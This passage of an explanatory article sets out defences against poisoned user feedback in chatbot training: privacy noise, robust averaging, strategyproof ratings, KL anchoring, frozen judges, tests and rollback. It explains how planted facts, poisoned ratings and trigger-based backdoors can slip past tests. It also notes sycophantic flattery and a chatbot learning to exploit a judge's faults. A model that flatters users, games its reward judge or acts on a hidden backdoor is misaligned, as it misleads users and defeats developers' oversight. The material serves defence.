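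Differential privacy also reduces the performance of newer models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning at *ε* = 3 cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-2B from 87.2% to 78.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Loosening the guarantee to *ε* = 8 recovered less than one percentage point. VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight model from the same family, was trained with differential privacy throughout pre-training. The paper introducing it, *VaultGemma* (2025), reports that it is still less capable than models trained without privacy.

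Services with few users lose the most performance, because the developer divides the same amount of noise among fewer people. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) warns of a major drop in such cases. A chatbot for a language with few speakers would therefore lose more quality than one for English, and a small group of attackers could also influence it more easily.

Noise is easier to tolerate if it affects only part of the training. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply differential privacy only to the reward model. Training a chatbot with that reward model does not weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as the developer does not use the ratings again. Their method did better than earlier private methods, but privacy still added to the usual error. The method also limits only what attackers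 can do through ratings.

These guarantees describe the worst case, and protection may be better in practice. Xie and colleagues cite several experiments in which clipping and noise weakened backdoors without formal proof. But no amount of noise would protect a model from a mistaken belief that many users share, such as the gardeners' belief in coffee grounds, because differential privacy limits what a model learns from each person and deliberately preserves what many people have in common.

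### Averages that outliers cannot move

Robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average with a rule that a few extreme values can't shift far, such as the median. If five users' data would move a weight by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100 units, the average would move it by 21.6 units and the median by 2.

Researchers usually assume that fewer than half of the participants are bad. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) makes this assumption and finds that participants who can send any update they like do more damage than those who only have corrupted data. Chatbot users can only corrupt the data, because the developer calculates the updates. Robust rules used to be slow for models with many weights, but *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one that is fast enough for modern neural networks. The rule neutralised many known attacks and reduced accuracy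 only slightly when there was no attack.

How much damage remains depends on how the number of false labels grows. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that learns from *K* comparisons, of which an attacker reverses at most *C*. They prove that the total reward it loses, compared with the best possible behaviour, is at most roughly

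$$a\sqrt{K} + bC$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the problem. Dividing by *K* gives the average loss, *a*/√*K* + *bC*/*K*. If an attacker reverses 100 labels and stops, both parts shrink towards zero as honest comparisons accumulate. If attackers keep reversing 1% of the labels, the second part never shrinks. The proof assumes a simple linear reward, so it describes a tendency more than the size of the loss in a chatbot.

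Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for their defence, which drops the preference pairs where a reversed label would do the most damage. Their error bound has one part for the attack that survives and another for the honest information lost with the dropped pairs. A stricter defence reduces the first part and usually increases the second.

Robust rules can do more harm than good when honest people differ a lot. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained a model across ten connected computers. Each held pictures of only one handwritten digit, and one of the ten had false labels. In one of two network layouts, five robust rules became much less accurate, while a plain weighted average stayed reliable. A likely reason is that an honest computer with the only pictures of a digit looks like an outlier.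 Speakers of a rare dialect could also look like outliers to a chatbot's developer. False labels also distort a plain average less than arbitrary updates can.

A developer can also assign each account's data to one of many groups, train a separate model on each group, and let the models vote. An attacker with *k* accounts can then corrupt at most *k* votes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines this kind of voting with noise in the input to prove that a backdoor of limited size cannot change a classifier's answer. Its experiments used two collections of small images. Voting works much better for choosing among ten labels than for writing a paragraph, and training dozens of large models would be very expensive.

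### Ratings that reward honesty

Some raters exaggerate to get their way. Suppose three people rate how formal a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 5 and 6. The average is 4.3. If the third person says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.7, much closer to the 6 that person wants. The median is 5 either way, so exaggerating gains nothing. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting.

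*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing training methods are not strategyproof, meaning that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. But strategyproof methods can also produce poor models. With *k* raters, any such method will, in the worst case, give people on average no more than 1/*k* of the satisfaction that the best model would. This follows from a classic theorem about voting, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between two fixed options.

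They avoid this result by accepting a method that is only approximately strategyproof, and by assuming that the features of a reply can vary independently. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. If every rater makes *n* comparisons, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The model's shortfall from the best one is at most on the order of

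$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features. This suits a small panel of busy raters. With 100 raters, the second term becomes small only if each of them makes well over 10,000 comparisons. Chatbots have the opposite, millions of users who hardly ever rate anything, although the real shortfall may be smaller than the limit.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that the developer already knows each person's reported preferences and that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, they prove that two rules are strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. The first rule is to hold a vote on each question that counts the direction of each person's preference but not its strength. The second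 is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. A single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, so the developer doesn't have to let one person's preferences determine how the chatbot behaves.

These schemes remove the reason to lie, but an attacker can still gain influence by opening more accounts. In the lottery, an attacker with 25 of 1,000 accounts has a 2.5% chance of deciding the outcome. The schemes also don't stop protesters who want the model to fail, since they can report that preference honestly.

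### Keeping the model near a reference

Developers can limit a whole update as well as each user's part in it. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt *x*, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

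where *r* is the reward for a reply *y*, *p*_ref is the reference model's probability and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the two models agree and grows quickly when the new model favours replies that the reference model considered unlikely. Raising a reply's probability from 40% to 50%, when there is only one alternative, gives a divergence of 0.02. Raising it from 1% to 50% gives 1.6.

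The best trade-off has a simple form. If reply A earns a higher reward than reply B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by

$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model praises a certain product in 1% of its replies, and poisoned ratings raise the reward for that praise by one point. With a penalty weight of *β* = 0.5, the share of replies with praise rises to about 7%. With a weaker penalty of *β* = 0.1, it rises to more than 99%.

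The choice of reference model also matters. If the developer uses the previous version each time, and the poisoned ratings stay the same, the share of praise goes from 1% to 7%, then 36%, then 80%. If the reference is always the original model, the share rises to 7% and stays there. Similarly, Roe and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped traits from growing. But a fixed reference also holds back changes that the developer wants, and after a year of improvements it may be badly out of date. The developer then has to choose a new one, preferably after checking it more thoroughly than an ordinary release.

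Anchor data has the same drawback. In the earlier example, it held back a museum's correct new opening hours along with the users' opinions. It also protects only the behaviour it covers. Williams and colleagues found that general safety examples helped little, so anchor examples should include situations in which users are likely to reward a bad reply. People should write and update the anchor examples, because examples taken from recent logs would drift with the model.

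### A judge that does not learn

The model that judges replies or interprets feedback can also drift. If the chatbot judges itself, every mistake it learns can affect its next judgement, as happened to Kongsilp's shopping model. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method of learning from the next message, the model being trained also interprets that message. They hold the interpreter fixed only during each update, so a model that has learned to give in to objections will treat later objections more generously.

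The paper mentions other research that uses an external, frozen model to turn feedback into rewards. It also suggests giving the interpreting model written principles about how to treat what users say, but does not test this.

A frozen judge can't absorb the users' bias, but it keeps whatever faults it started with. The chatbot can learn to exploit those faults, and it is likely to find more of them the longer it trains against the same judge. To detect this, a developer can also score the chatbot's responses with a second judge that never supplies rewards. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's do not, the chatbot is probably learning to exploit the training judge's faults.

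### Tests before release

Before releasing an update, a developer can compare the new version with the previous one on questions kept out of training. OpenAI had no such test for flattery before its April 2025 update and later promised to add one.

To test for flattery, a developer can object to the model's correct answers and count how often it changes them. The developer can also ask for its opinion of the same poem twice, presenting the poem once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. To test for political bias, the developer can ask both versions of the model the same disputed questions in several languages, since training in one language can change answers in others.

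Planted facts are harder to test for because nobody can list every product and obscure illness. One approach is to draw the questions from the new data. If a claim appears in conversations from several accounts but the old version of the model does not make it, the developer can ask both versions about it and check their answers against an outside source. The test should include both free answers and choices between given answers, because the facts that Hilel and colleagues planted appeared much less often in free answers than in choices.

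Small changes are easy to miss. In the earlier example, a model that was evenly divided on an issue moved to 52% after one update and 63% after ten. With 1,000 answers from each version, chance alone typically produces a difference of about two points, so the first shift would be hard to tell from chance. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 10,000 answers from each version. Comparing the tenth version with the original would reveal the 13-point shift even with 1,000 answers from each.

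If a rule permits up to three points of change per release, ten releases could add up to 30 points. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the total change from a fixed earlier version. *Data Security in Large Language Models* notes that even imperceptible changes to training data can accumulate, and lists secure model updates among the problems that still need research.

### Why a backdoor passes

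A model with a backdoor can pass all of these tests because it behaves normally unless a prompt contains the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents passed ordinary tests in much the same way. Testers can't feasibly try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and testing a million per second would take more than 30 years. The trigger might also be a situation instead of a phrase, such as a user seeming dependent on the chatbot.

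Average measures can also miss a backdoor. One that makes a one-in-a-million reply certain, but only on one prompt in 100,000, increases the average KL divergence by about 0.0001, far less than an ordinary update does. Finding and removing one backdoor may leave others in place. *Data Security in Large Language Models* describes research in which several hidden triggers coexisted in one model without interfering with one another.

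### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users before everyone gets it. If an update causes harmful advice in one conversation in 100,000, a set of 1,000 test questions will almost certainly miss it, but a trial with a million conversations should contain about ten cases. Someone still has to recognise them, and if the trial measures only user approval, the fault may make the new version look better, as happened with GPT-4o. A staged release will seldom reveal a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until everyone has the new version before using the trigger.

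If a problem appears after release, the developer can roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This is harder when the damage built up slowly, because a version from last week still has most of the damage and one from last year lacks a year of improvements. The developer can instead retrain from a trusted version without the suspect data, but this requires a record of whose data went into each version. Companies that unlink chats from accounts to protect privacy may not have that record.

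After a developer rolls back the weights, conversations with the faulty version remain in the log. If the developer forgets to exclude them from training, the next version can pick up the same fault. Excluding them doesn't stop users from repeating the faulty version's errors in new messages.

### Not training on users' conversations

A developer can avoid most of these problems by not training on users' conversations at all. Chats and ratings then can't poison the weights, and the model can't absorb users' opinions from them. Attackers can still plant text on public web pages that the model trains on, and paid annotators can still be biased or dishonest.

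The published benefits of training on conversations are mostly modest. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, gains on AlpacaEval ranged from 0.9 points for a version of OLMo 3 to 8.2 for Qwen3-4B, and Cursor reported small improvements to its coding agent. These averages may understate what is lost by limiting such training, because users reveal failures that nobody at the company would have thought to test.

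Developers can keep much of that information without training on the conversations directly. They can read a sample to find out where the model fails, then pay experts to write new questions and answers, and use the rest of the log only for testing. An attacker can still influence which problems the developers notice, but not the answers used for training. This approach takes a lot of expert time, and experts can't cover every language and subject that users bring up.

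Developers could also confine each user's influence to that user's own chats by storing it as notes in a memory or as a small set of added weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a model could learn three compatible preferences in turn, from 500 interactions each, without losing the earlier ones. If such weights affected only the user who shaped them, an attacker would mainly poison their own chatbot, but a user who rewards harmful encouragement would still get more of it.
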